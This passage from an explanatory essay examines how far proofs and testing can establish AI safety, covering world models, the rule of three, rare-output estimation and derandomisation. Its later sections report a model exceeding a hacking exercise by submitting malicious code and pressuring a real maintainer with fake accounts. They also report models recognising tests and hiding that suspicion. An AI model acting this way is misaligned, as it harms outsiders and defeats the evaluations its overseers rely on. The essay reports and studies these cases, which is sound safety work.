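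Engineers are now trying to extend proofs to lower layers of the system. Fonseca reports in *Full-stack verification is the new trend* that the company SF-Tensor is writing a formal description of PTX, a low-level language for Nvidia's GPUs, in order to prove GPU programs correct. Another company, Harmonic, is using its AI agent Aristotle to verify software and hardware. Each success replaces an assumption about a lower layer with a proof, but a proof about a chip's design can't rule out a manufacturing fault in a particular chip.

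Software is also only part of most machines. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to show that the landing software was free of certain internal faults. About half of Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. If those figures still applied, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

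### Adding the world to the proof

Some researchers want proofs to cover a system's effects on its surroundings, not just its outputs. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that an AI system should come with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts: a world model, a safety specification that covers these effects, and a verifier. The verifier produces either a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

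Suppose an AI controls the flow of water into a 100-litre tank that starts half full. The specification is that the tank never overflows. According to the world model, the pump adds at most 5 litres a minute, no water enters any other way, and a safety valve works. Once a minute, the valve checks the level and shuts off the pump for the next minute if the tank holds 95 litres or more. The proof has two cases:

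1. If the tank holds less than 95 litres, it gains at most 5 litres before the next check, so it stays below 100.
2. If it holds 95 litres or more, the pump is off and the level can't rise.

The tank therefore never overflows, whatever the AI does, even if the AI is a huge neural network that nobody understands or chooses its actions at random. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point about their framework, which doesn't depend on how the AI was built or whether people can interpret it.

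Rain could still fill the tank, even if the proof contained no error, because the world model left rain out. Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and to err on the side of caution where possible. Here that might mean adding the heaviest rainfall on record to the model, or putting a lid on the tank.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety each type would provide if it worked. Near the bottom is a learned simulator that nobody can inspect. Higher up are models of cause and effect that human experts have fully checked, and above those are models proved to be faithful simplifications of the laws of physics. The top level uses no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. A sampler that blocks one token meets such a specification, since no fact about the world could make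 it emit that token.

Few important specifications are like that. For example, whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on who follows it and what happens next. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring instead that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful. Verifying that would take a reliable way to read a network's beliefs, but replacing a single word with a synonym could change the labels that Ladner and Althoff studied.

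### Is the world too complicated to model?

Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers to this objection. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a proof that covers n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is correct, but a useful guarantee requires a very accurate model. If the tank's model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong in any minute, the proof guarantees only about a 59% chance of getting through a year without an overflow. A 99% guarantee would require reducing the model's chance of error to about one in 52 million per minute. It is also unclear how anyone would establish such a figure, since the errors that matter most are the ones the modellers didn't think of.

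Their second answer is that a dangerous AI would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, which would be possible only if the world were predictable enough to model. This is less convincing, because an AI could carry out a harmful plan without a model good enough to prove that no harmful plan would work. Similarly, a burglar needs to find only one way into a house and can change plans along the way, while the owner has to secure every door and window.

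The third and best answer is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. If a tank's designers write "no water enters any other way", a reviewer can ask about rain. People can then see what they need to check, though this doesn't provide the 100% guarantee that Yampolskiy demands.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing things a person might do, without giving probabilities, and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. This is non-determinism in Dijkstra's sense, and it avoids having to predict anyone's choice. But it is hard to decide how much the list should include. No useful chemistry tutor will pass if the list includes everything a person could do with a chemistry lesson, but the proof doesn't cover malicious uses if the list leaves them out.

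### Hardware that demands a proof

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro proposed building proof requirements into physical machines. They started from the premise that even a superintelligence can't do what is provably impossible. Before running a program, an AI would have to supply a proof that the program obeyed certain rules. A small checker would examine the proof, and the hardware would block any program whose proof failed. Sensors would detect tampering with the hardware and erase the cryptographic keys it needed to work.

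They also had other machines in mind, such as DNA synthesisers that can't make certain pathogens and AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time. Anyone plotting to release an engineered virus would then have to get past several separate barriers.

In his article, Dickson attacks this proposal and the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues. He notes that no drone or DNA synthesiser comes with a proof of safe behaviour today, although such proofs would be worth a lot of money. Omohundro replied at length in the discussion that followed.

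Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over several years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell of 2 billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. Hatfield-Dodds makes the same objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, and says that proposals like this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

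Omohundro answered that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday matter. That doesn't help much, because knowing the laws is very different from being able to calculate what they imply for a living body. His better answer is that a synthesiser can refuse any sequence that lacks a digital signature from an authority, so it doesn't have to work out whether the sequence is harmful. Engineers might well be able to prove that the machine never makes an unsigned sequence. Such a proof would be valuable, but the authority would still have to judge which sequences are harmful. If it signed a dangerous one by mistake, the machine would make it even though the proof was correct.

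Dickson asks how anyone could prove that a chatbot never spreads misinformation. Its developers can't know whether a user will keep an answer private or put it in a political speech, and even a genuine photograph can mislead people who see it out of context. Omohundro and Tegmark would require proof that a human is behind each post. That might stop mass posting by bots, but it wouldn't stop a person from posting false text written by an AI, so Dickson has the stronger argument here.

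A simulation also needs data about starting conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that even with perfect physics, we couldn't tell whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells. Dickson thinks the problem deserves much more attention. Google's researchers spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, producing 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take up about 1.4 million petabytes.

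Omohundro replied that a proof doesn't have to be a simulation, and gave the example of a weight on a spring. If there is no friction, its total energy

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

never changes, where m is the mass, v the speed, k the stiffness of the spring and x the distance from the resting point. Since ½mv² can't be negative, x can never exceed √(2E/k). Anyone who knows an upper limit for the energy therefore knows how far the weight can ever travel, without knowing where it started. The energy is an invariant, like the random walker's range. This is a good answer for machines that engineers can design around an invariant. Nobody has found a comparable quantity that keeps a human body healthy or a society stable, so it doesn't meet Dickson's examples.

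**Deliberate attack.** Omohundro argued that formal models can be trustworthy by pointing to the world's roughly 5 million bridges, which engineers design by precise rules and which very rarely collapse. A program could check a proof that a new design follows those rules. Another participant objected that the rules work because the engineers want the bridge to stand, and that a designer who wanted it to fall could probably follow every rule and still make it collapse. The objection is serious for designs by an AI that people don't trust. Omohundro agreed that current rules probably wouldn't withstand a powerful adversary, and said they would have to become much stricter.

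His other bridge example shows how a model can leave something out. In 2024, a container ship lost power and hit a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. The bridge collapsed and six people died. A proof that the bridge could carry its traffic would not have helped unless the model included a drifting ship.

**Matching the proof to the machine.** Suppose a DNA synthesiser arrives with a valid proof. Dickson asks how the buyer can know that the proof describes this particular machine, with no hidden parts or manufacturing defects. The problem is worse for a chatbot running on a distant server. Omohundro proposes combining tamper sensors with a trustworthy record of each component's history. These would make cheating harder, but the sensors are also physical devices, so Fetzer's objection applies to them too. Ammann lists the same problem among those that still need work.

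**Help from AI.** Omohundro expected AI to make proofs easy to produce within a few years. Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs but doubted that it would soon help with models and specifications. Both predictions look largely right so far. Murray used Claude Code and ChatGPT to develop the Rocq proofs, and personally checked the definitions, axioms and main theorems. Ammann likewise expects people to focus more on specifications and assumptions as AI does more of the proving.

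Omohundro also overstated Gödel's completeness theorem when he said it guarantees that a proof of safety exists for any system that really is safe. The theorem guarantees a proof only of statements that hold in every structure that fits the axioms, and a statement can be true of the actual system without holding in all of them. For example, Pérez-Acle's program that searches for its own safety certificate is safe, but a sound checker can never certify it. The mistake weakens the proposal only slightly, because Omohundro wants engineers to design systems so that proofs will be possible.

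### What became of ARIA's programme

The largest test of these ideas is *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has run since mid-2024. ARIA is a public funding body, and Dalrymple became a programme director there. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", a system that would let a powerful AI act in areas such as electricity grids and clinical trials only when its actions came with a mathematical guarantee. ARIA hoped that success would persuade the world to use powerful AI only in this way.

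In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the plan that would have spent £18 million on developing specialised AI for the gatekeeper. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably soon be able to do most of that work. ARIA put the money into software tools for writing and checking proofs instead.

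ARIA then dropped the second phase of its projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application. The first-phase projects could continue to their planned end. In one, a team interviewed more than 80 pharmaceutical supply chain workers and built mathematical models of those supply chains. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director.

Ammann's revised plan of May 2026 also says that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. ARIA had hoped that developers might not make the most dangerous AI openly available, but now considers that hope disproved. The programme therefore focuses on making society more resilient, for instance by protecting critical software against attacks that use AI.

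The change moves ARIA's programme to the area where Dickson's objections are weakest. Dalrymple named a verified firewall as his leading idea for a first demonstration, and a firewall's surroundings are mostly other software and streams of data, which engineers can describe exactly. ARIA didn't give the difficulty of modelling the physical world as its reason for the change, so the change is not direct evidence for Dickson's view.

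A call for proposals opened in May 2026 for teams to build verified security software and for another team to attack it. The builders have to state their assumptions and the kinds of attack their proofs cover, and the attacking team will then test each finished system for weaknesses that the proof didn't rule out. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026) lists £2.5–3.5 million for each building team and £2–3 million for the attacking team. By early December, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme had not yet announced the winners of the first round but was accepting further proposals on a rolling basis.

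## How much safety can testing show?

Nobody has a proof that covers everything a chatbot might do, so the evidence for its safety comes mostly from tests. Tests can't meet Yampolskiy's standard of "always 100% safe" unless they cover every input, but we can calculate how much probabilistic safety a given number of tests supports.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of its uses, and each test is an independent draw from those uses. The chance that n tests all pass is

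(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ᵖⁿ.

At 95% confidence, testers who see no failures in n tests can reject any failure rate p that would have given a clean record less than a 5% chance. The largest rate they can't reject satisfies e⁻ᵖⁿ = 0.05, so pn = ln 20 ≈ 3. The upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*.

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If people use the system a billion times a day, that could mean as many as 300,000 failures a day. The true number might be zero, but the tests can't show whether it is. Even after ten million tests without a failure, there could still be as many as 300 failures a day.

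Raising the confidence level takes fewer extra tests than showing a much lower failure rate. Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence changes the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to 6.9/n, so showing the same rate takes a little over twice as many tests. Showing a rate ten times lower at the same confidence takes ten times as many.

### A billion hours

Aviation regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this by testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years on one machine, or 34 years on 10,000 machines.

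Butler and Finelli (1993) made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. For a failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour flight, they calculated an expected test time of more than a million years on one computer and 114 years on 10,000. One of the two shortcuts they examined, extrapolating from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, also needed far too much testing.

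The other was redundancy. If three separately written programs each fail once in 10,000 runs, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together only about three times in 100 million runs. But an earlier experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson had found that programs written by separate teams failed on the same inputs more often than independence would predict. Showing that failures are independent at such low rates would itself take an infeasible amount of testing. Using one AI model to check another has the same problem, because models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

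Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a clean record says about the future. Suppose testers begin with no idea of the failure rate and treat every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n clean tests, the chance that the next n uses will also be clean is

∫(1 − p)²ⁿ dp ÷ ∫(1 − p)ⁿ dp = (n + 1)/(2n + 1) ≈ ½.

A billion hours without a failure would therefore justify only about even odds of getting through another billion.

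The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) starts from the American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to do this. If some deaths occurred, estimating the rate to within 20% would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years. Police-reported crashes are much more common, at about 190 per 100 million miles, so the same test for crashes would take 1.6 million crash-free miles, which the fleet could drive in a month.

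Strictly speaking, a system's test record starts again whenever the developer changes the software. AI companies replace their models every few months, so a model rarely has time to build up a long record.

### What earlier evidence adds

Testers usually know something about a system before they test it. Suppose engineers have good reason to be 90% sure that a program never fails, perhaps because it is small and they have proved most of it correct. Let x be the chance that a flawed program would pass n tests. The chance that it passes them and then fails at least once in the next n uses is x(1 − x), which can't exceed ¼. The overall chance of a clean record followed by a failure is therefore at most 10% × ¼ = 2.5%. The chance of a clean record is at least 90%, so the chance of a failure in the next n uses, given a clean record, is below 3%. For the testers who began with no idea of the failure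 rate, that chance was about 50%.

The engineers had most of that assurance before the tests, because they already put the chance of any flaw at only 10%. Littlewood and Strigini stressed that someone who wants to be confident of a million hours without failure, but can test for only a thousand, has to be nearly that confident before testing starts.

Proofs can provide some of the initial confidence. After the proof about the water tank, only its assumptions had to be tested, such as whether the safety valve works. Those assumptions are much narrower than the claim that the AI never causes a flood.

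Starting with 90% confidence that a system is flawless is harder to justify for a language model. The formula that turns scores into probabilities never gives a token zero probability. If the sampler can pick from the whole vocabulary, every possible text has some chance of appearing, including every harmful one. Such a model can't be flawless, so the 90% starting confidence is unjustified. A model at temperature 0 could be flawless in principle, but nobody has yet found a good reason to believe that one is.

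### Failures too rare to see

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much a single test per prompt can miss. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests, such as one for an email that would trick people into revealing their bank details, and made no attempt to get around the models' safety training. For each request, they compared one answer at temperature 0 with 10,000 random samples. Another model judged which answers were harmful.

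| Model | Requests with a harmful answer at temperature 0 | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Taking 10,000 samples for every request is slow, so Angell and colleagues used *importance sampling*. They altered each model's internal activity to make a version that gives harmful answers more readily, sampled from that version, and corrected for the difference. Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 in the original model and 1 in 10 in the altered one. About 50 of 500 samples from the altered model will be harmful. Each counts as a thousandth of a failure, because the original model is a thousand times less likely to produce it. The estimate is 50 × 0.001 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000, which matches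 the original model's probability. Plain sampling would probably have found nothing in 500 tries. In their experiments, the method matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

*Weighted ensemble* sampling does not need an altered model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) has the original model write many answers in parallel, pausing at intervals. At each pause, a program groups the partial answers by the model's internal activity, copies answers in sparse groups and drops some from crowded ones. It adjusts their weights so that the estimate is correct on average. In a small model that writes children's stories, for an event with a probability of about 1 in 80,000, the best version needed about half as many samples as plain sampling. Its average over 40 runs was within about 4% of the reference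 value, but individual runs varied by more than the reference value itself.

Liu and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B on three kinds of harmful request, where harmful answers had probabilities between 0.25% and 3.8%. Their method's errors were 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for the method of Angell and colleagues with the same number of samples. The reference value for the lowest probability is uncertain by about 20% because it is based on only about 25 harmful answers. Plain sampling can find failures this common, so the results provide little evidence of how well the method works on a one-in-a-billion failure.

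### Extrapolating from the worst cases

A precise estimate for each tested prompt doesn't cover untested ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tried to predict from a small sample how bad the worst prompt in a large set would be, much as engineers predict the size of a thousand-year flood from a century of records.

For each prompt, they measured the probability p of a harmful answer. They then fitted a straight line to the ten worst prompts, relating −log(−log p) to the logarithm of how rare such a prompt is. Suppose, for example, that the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 10,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved while the number of prompts has grown a hundredfold. If the pattern continues, the worst of a million prompts will have a probability of 10⁻², or 1%.

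The main experiment used up to 100,000 model-written questions about each of 19 dangerous substances. From 900 questions, the method predicted the highest probability of a harmful output among 90,000 questions to within a factor of ten in 86% of cases. Across all the misuse tests, it underestimated the worst case 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. To save computation, most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence. In a smaller experiment that counted any answer containing a key piece of information, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

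Accuracy to within a factor of ten is good enough for deciding which risks to investigate, but it is a poor basis for a guarantee. The forecasts also covered at most a thousand times as many queries as the tests. Going from 10,000 tests to a billion uses a day is a factor of 100,000, and nobody has checked whether the linear trend continues that far.

### Estimating from a model's internals

Sampling methods must find a failure, or something close to one, before they can estimate its probability. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for methods that avoid this requirement. They used small deterministic models, with one to four layers, running at temperature 0 on random inputs. They estimated how often each model would output particular tokens whose probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They found the true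 probabilities by running each model on 4.3 billion inputs, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

One of the paper's methods records the model's internal state on each of 65,536 inputs, splits every state into two parts, and combines each first part with every second part. This gives 4.3 billion artificial states, and the method counts how many of them would produce the token. It works well only if the two parts vary independently, which is not quite true. Importance sampling, which searches for inputs that actually produce the token, was more accurate.

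But a search can fail completely. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code designed so that nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output. We can still easily estimate the probability of any given output by treating the outputs as random. A hidden trigger in a neural network might be just as hard to find.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out that Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which real testers wouldn't have. Without the adjustment, the search methods often found nothing for the rarest tokens and estimated their probability as zero. Parulekar and Liu's method breaks a rare event into stages. A 1 in 100 million event might consist of eight stages, each with a 1 in 10 chance of following from the last. The method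 estimates each chance separately by moving through possible internal states towards the ones that produce the token.

When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method beat the others on two of the three models and tied with Wu and Hilton's splitting method on the third. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the splitting method did best because it tends to overestimate. Overestimating is safer than underestimating, but neither method guarantees an upper bound.

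*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows how to estimate a network's average output from its weights, without running the network on sample inputs. So far the method works for simple networks with random weights. Training gives weights a structure that contains everything the model has learned, and the method doesn't account for that structure.

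### When use differs from the tests

These figures assume that real use resembles the tests. Developers who test at temperature 0 and then release a model that samples its answers break this assumption, as the table of harmful answers shows. Small changes in wording matter too. Angell and colleagues used a separate model to reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways without changing its meaning. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the worst rewording raised Phi-4's probability of giving a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

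Some people also search for failures on purpose. If one prompt in a billion gets past a model's safety training, ordinary users will rarely type it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time and post it online. Rabin's primality test withstands such an attacker because its error bound holds for every number separately, whereas the rule of three only bounds the average failure rate over the prompts that testers drew. Attackers can also repeat a request. By the same arithmetic as the rule of three, if each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, 30,000 independent attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success.

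Testers also have to notice the failures. If they catch only half, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a missed failure. The company searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems and found three, but it had overlooked a group of transcripts that contained a fourth. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. That is reassuring, but it doesn't establish a failure rate of 4 in 481 million, because in most of those transcripts the model may have had no opportunity to break into anything.

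### When a model recognises the test

A model that can tell when someone is testing it might behave well only then. Suppose it recognises a fraction r of the tests and always behaves well on those. Only the other n(1 − r) tests say anything about real use, so the bound becomes

3 / (n(1 − r)).

If the model recognises 99% of 10,000 tests as tests, passing them all is no stronger evidence of safety than passing 100 tests it doesn't recognise, and its failure rate in real use could be as high as 3%. If it recognises every test, passing them gives no evidence about its failure rate in real use.

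An incident in July 2026 made this a practical concern. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with a live internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

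In October, AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32% and the older Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%. Newer Claude models did so much less often, with 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5.

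Anthropic's training may have improved, but the newer models also suspected far more often that they were being tested for alignment (whether they act as people intend). Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement is real. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation.

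Even at face value, a score of zero doesn't show that a model will never attack. A model that never attacks in 300 independent runs could still have an attack rate of 1%, and runs that share 100 scenarios are weaker evidence because they aren't fully independent. The drop from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 also shows that one version's results may be a poor guide to the next version's.

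Suspicion can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were made up. It might attack less often if it believed the targets were real.

AISI measured suspicion partly by reading the reasoning that models write before they act, which may miss some suspicion. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic looked inside an earlier model, Mythos Preview, and found signs in about 29% of transcripts that the model suspected a test but didn't write this down.

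Asking a model what it would do cannot replace observing what it does. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the July incident with up to 16 added pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16 included, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every run they sampled.

Wu and Hilton suggest using rare-event estimation here by choosing a distribution of inputs broad enough to give at least a tiny probability to anything the model might meet in real use, then estimating the probability of a catastrophic action across that distribution. In principle, this would count failures that occur only outside recognisable tests. But Wu and Hilton's methods, like Parulekar and Liu's, have so far estimated only the probabilities of single tokens in models with four layers or fewer. The sampling methods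 of Angell and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues handle whole answers from larger models, but only single replies to a given prompt. Estimating the risk from an agent that plans a break-in over several hours is much harder.

### Testing deterministic and random systems

The rule of three applies to both deterministic and random systems. If a system passes 10,000 tests, each with a different prompt drawn from real use, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. For a random system, each test draws a seed as well as a prompt.

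Determinism makes a difference when testers want to know about one particular prompt. A single run of a deterministic system shows how it will respond to that prompt every time, as long as the software and hardware stay the same. For a random system, 3,000 clean runs only show that the chance of failure on that prompt is below 1 in 1,000. Determinism also stops users from getting a harmful answer by repeating the same question, though they can still reword it. This matters because many of the 313 requests eventually produced a harmful answer.

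This advantage is small compared with the number of possible prompts. With 3 million runs, testers could establish how a deterministic model responds to 3 million prompts, or reach the 1-in-1,000 bound on each of 1,000 prompts for a random one. Either way, nearly all possible prompts remain untested, and a deterministic model can detect a test as easily as a random one can.

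## Does determinism limit a system in novel domains?

Yampolskiy calls deterministic architectures "inadequate in novel domains". Taken literally, this means that a system copes worse with unfamiliar tasks without randomness. A simple way to check this is to take a language model that samples its words and fix the seed, which removes the randomness and changes nothing else.

### The same system with a fixed seed

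Suppose a chatbot gets 70% of a set of unfamiliar questions right, averaged over all its possible seeds. Each seed gives a deterministic version of the chatbot. These versions can't all score below the average, so at least one scores 70% or more.

Nearly all seeds do about equally well on a long test, so the operator doesn't have to search for a good one. If the chatbot has an independent 70% chance of answering each of 10,000 questions correctly, about 95% of seeds score between 69.1% and 70.9%. This is true whatever the questions are about, as long as nobody chose them based on the seed. So if a sampling system is good enough in a novel domain, almost every fixed-seed version of it is too, and a lack of randomness can't be what makes an architecture inadequate.

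Some systems do well by trying many answers and keeping the best. A deterministic program can do this too, by running through seeds 1 to 100 in order, so that it tries the same hundred answers every time.

### Derandomisation

Some randomised algorithms guarantee good performance on every input, not just on average across inputs. Rabin's primality test, for example, has an error bound that holds for every number, but it no longer does if a programmer fixes the seed. *Derandomisation* is the search for deterministic algorithms that keep such guarantees.

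A deterministic program can, in principle, replace a randomized algorithm by brute force. If the algorithm uses r random bits, and at least two thirds of all possible strings of r bits lead to the right answer, the program can run the algorithm on every string and take the majority answer. That answer is always right, but 1,000 bits allow about 10³⁰¹ strings, which is too many to try in practice. How much longer a deterministic program has to take is an open question.

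An algorithm is *polynomial-time* if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as n³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that deterministic algorithms can solve in polynomial time. BPP is the class that randomized algorithms can solve in polynomial time with an error probability of at most 1/3 on every input, which can be made as small as desired by repeating the algorithm. P = BPP is the conjecture that the two classes are the same, which would mean that randomness never saves more than a polynomial amount of time on these problems. For example, in 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a deterministic polynomial-time test for whether a number is prime. Their test relies on no conjecture, though the randomized test is still much faster in practice.

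Impagliazzo and Wigderson, in *P = BPP if E requires exponential circuits* (1997), derived the conjecture from an assumption about hard problems. *Pseudorandom generators without the XOR Lemma* (Sudan, Trevisan and Vadhan, 2000) states the result as P = BPP if some decision problem solvable in time 2^O(n) needs circuits of size 2^Ω(n) for all but finitely many input lengths n. Both bounds grow exponentially with n. A circuit here is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates built for one input length.

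The proof uses the fact that no fast algorithm can distinguish the answers to a hard enough problem from coin tosses. An algorithm that could do so could be turned into a small circuit for the problem, which the assumption rules out. A program can therefore start from a short seed, compute answers to the hard problem, and use them in place of random bits. If a 20-bit seed can generate the 1,000 bits an algorithm needs, trying every seed takes about a million runs, compared with about 10³⁰¹ for trying every 1,000-bit string.

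*Favorite Theorems* (2004), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, describes the hardness assumption as believable, but believable assumptions can be false. Researchers had built many results on the exponential-time hypothesis, which held that any algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the same blog, reports that OpenAI released a proof in October 2026 that the hypothesis is false. Impagliazzo and Wigderson's theorem relies on a different assumption, which requires only that one problem in a much larger class be sufficiently hard.

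Derandomisation made a big advance the same month. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, lists among OpenAI's results a full derandomisation of algorithms whose memory grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, which is enough to store a few counters and positions in the input. This means a deterministic algorithm can decide anything that such a randomised algorithm can, with similarly little memory. OpenAI followed this with a Lean proof, according to Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026). The result doesn't settle whether P = BPP, which concerns running time rather than memory.

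Even if P = BPP turned out to be false, that would do little to support the literal claim. An argument by Leonard Adleman shows that, for any given input length, there is a single string of bits that makes a suitably repeated random algorithm correct on every input of that length. For example, Rabin's test never makes a mistake on numbers below 2⁶⁴ if it uses the first 12 primes as its values of b. Finding such a string for each length is hard, but a system that only has to do well on most tasks can use almost any seed.

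### Opponents who can predict the next move

Randomness helps against an opponent who can predict a system's choices. In *matching pennies*, two players each choose heads or tails at the same time. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. A deterministic player whose program the opponent knows will lose every round. If the player shows heads with probability p, an opponent who knows p can limit the player's chance of winning to the smaller of p and 1 − p. The best choice is p = ½, which wins half the rounds on average whatever the opponent does.

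A deterministic program can get the same half by computing its choices from a seed that the opponent doesn't know. The seed has to be long, because an opponent with a computer can search all of the roughly 4.3 billion values of a 32-bit seed. After 40 rounds, usually only one value fits the record of play, and an opponent who finds it can win from then on. A cryptographic generator with a 256-bit seed prevents this search. The operator also has to change the seed between matches. Otherwise, an opponent who could restart the program would see the same moves again.

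Poker players face the same problem when they bluff. Suppose there is £100 in the pot and a player bets another £100, holding either a certain winner or a hopeless hand. The opponent must pay £100 for a chance to win £200, so calling is profitable only if more than a third of these bets are bluffs. An opponent who knows the player's strategy will always fold if the player never bluffs, and always call if the player bluffs with every weak hand. If exactly a third of the bets are bluffs, the opponent gains nothing from knowing the strategy. Game theorists call a plan that chooses between actions with set probabilities a *mixed strategy*.

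In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues published a mixed strategy for a two-player version of poker with fixed bet sizes. It is so close to perfect that a human lifetime of play wouldn't be enough to show that it isn't. The strategy is a fixed set of probabilities, so the only random part is the draw at each decision. Poker players may not need that draw, since they can let their hidden cards decide, for instance by bluffing only with weak hands that contain a particular suit. This rule is deterministic, but the cards act as a hidden seed, so an opponent who knows the rule and can't see the cards still can't tell which bets are bluffs.

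Identical systems can also block each other even when they aren't competing. Two copies of a deterministic robot that meet in a doorway may keep stepping to the same side forever. Early Ethernet networks had a similar problem when two machines transmitted at once, and solved it by making each wait a random time before trying again. Here too, it is enough to give each robot a different seed, such as its serial number.

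### Can better thinking always replace randomness?

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky goes further than the fixed-seed argument in *Worse Than Random* (2008). He argues that adding randomness improves an algorithm only if some step was doing worse than random, and that anyone who notices this can usually use that knowledge to write a better deterministic algorithm.

His example is a lock with 160,000 combinations. A program that enters 0-0-0-0 over and over will probably never open it. Entering random combinations takes 160,000 tries on average. This is much better because it repeats failed combinations less often, but a program that goes through the combinations in order never repeats one. That program takes about 80,000 tries on average and never more than 160,000, while the random program has a 37% chance of still being locked out after 160,000 tries.

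Language models have a similar fault. Ari Holtzman and colleagues showed in 2019 that GPT-2 tends to repeat itself endlessly when it always picks the most probable continuation. Sampling stops the repetition without requiring true randomness. A sampler with a fixed seed is just as deterministic as one that always picks the top token, and it doesn't get stuck in the same way. Yudkowsky similarly argues that in ordinary software, a decent deterministic generator works as well as physical noise.

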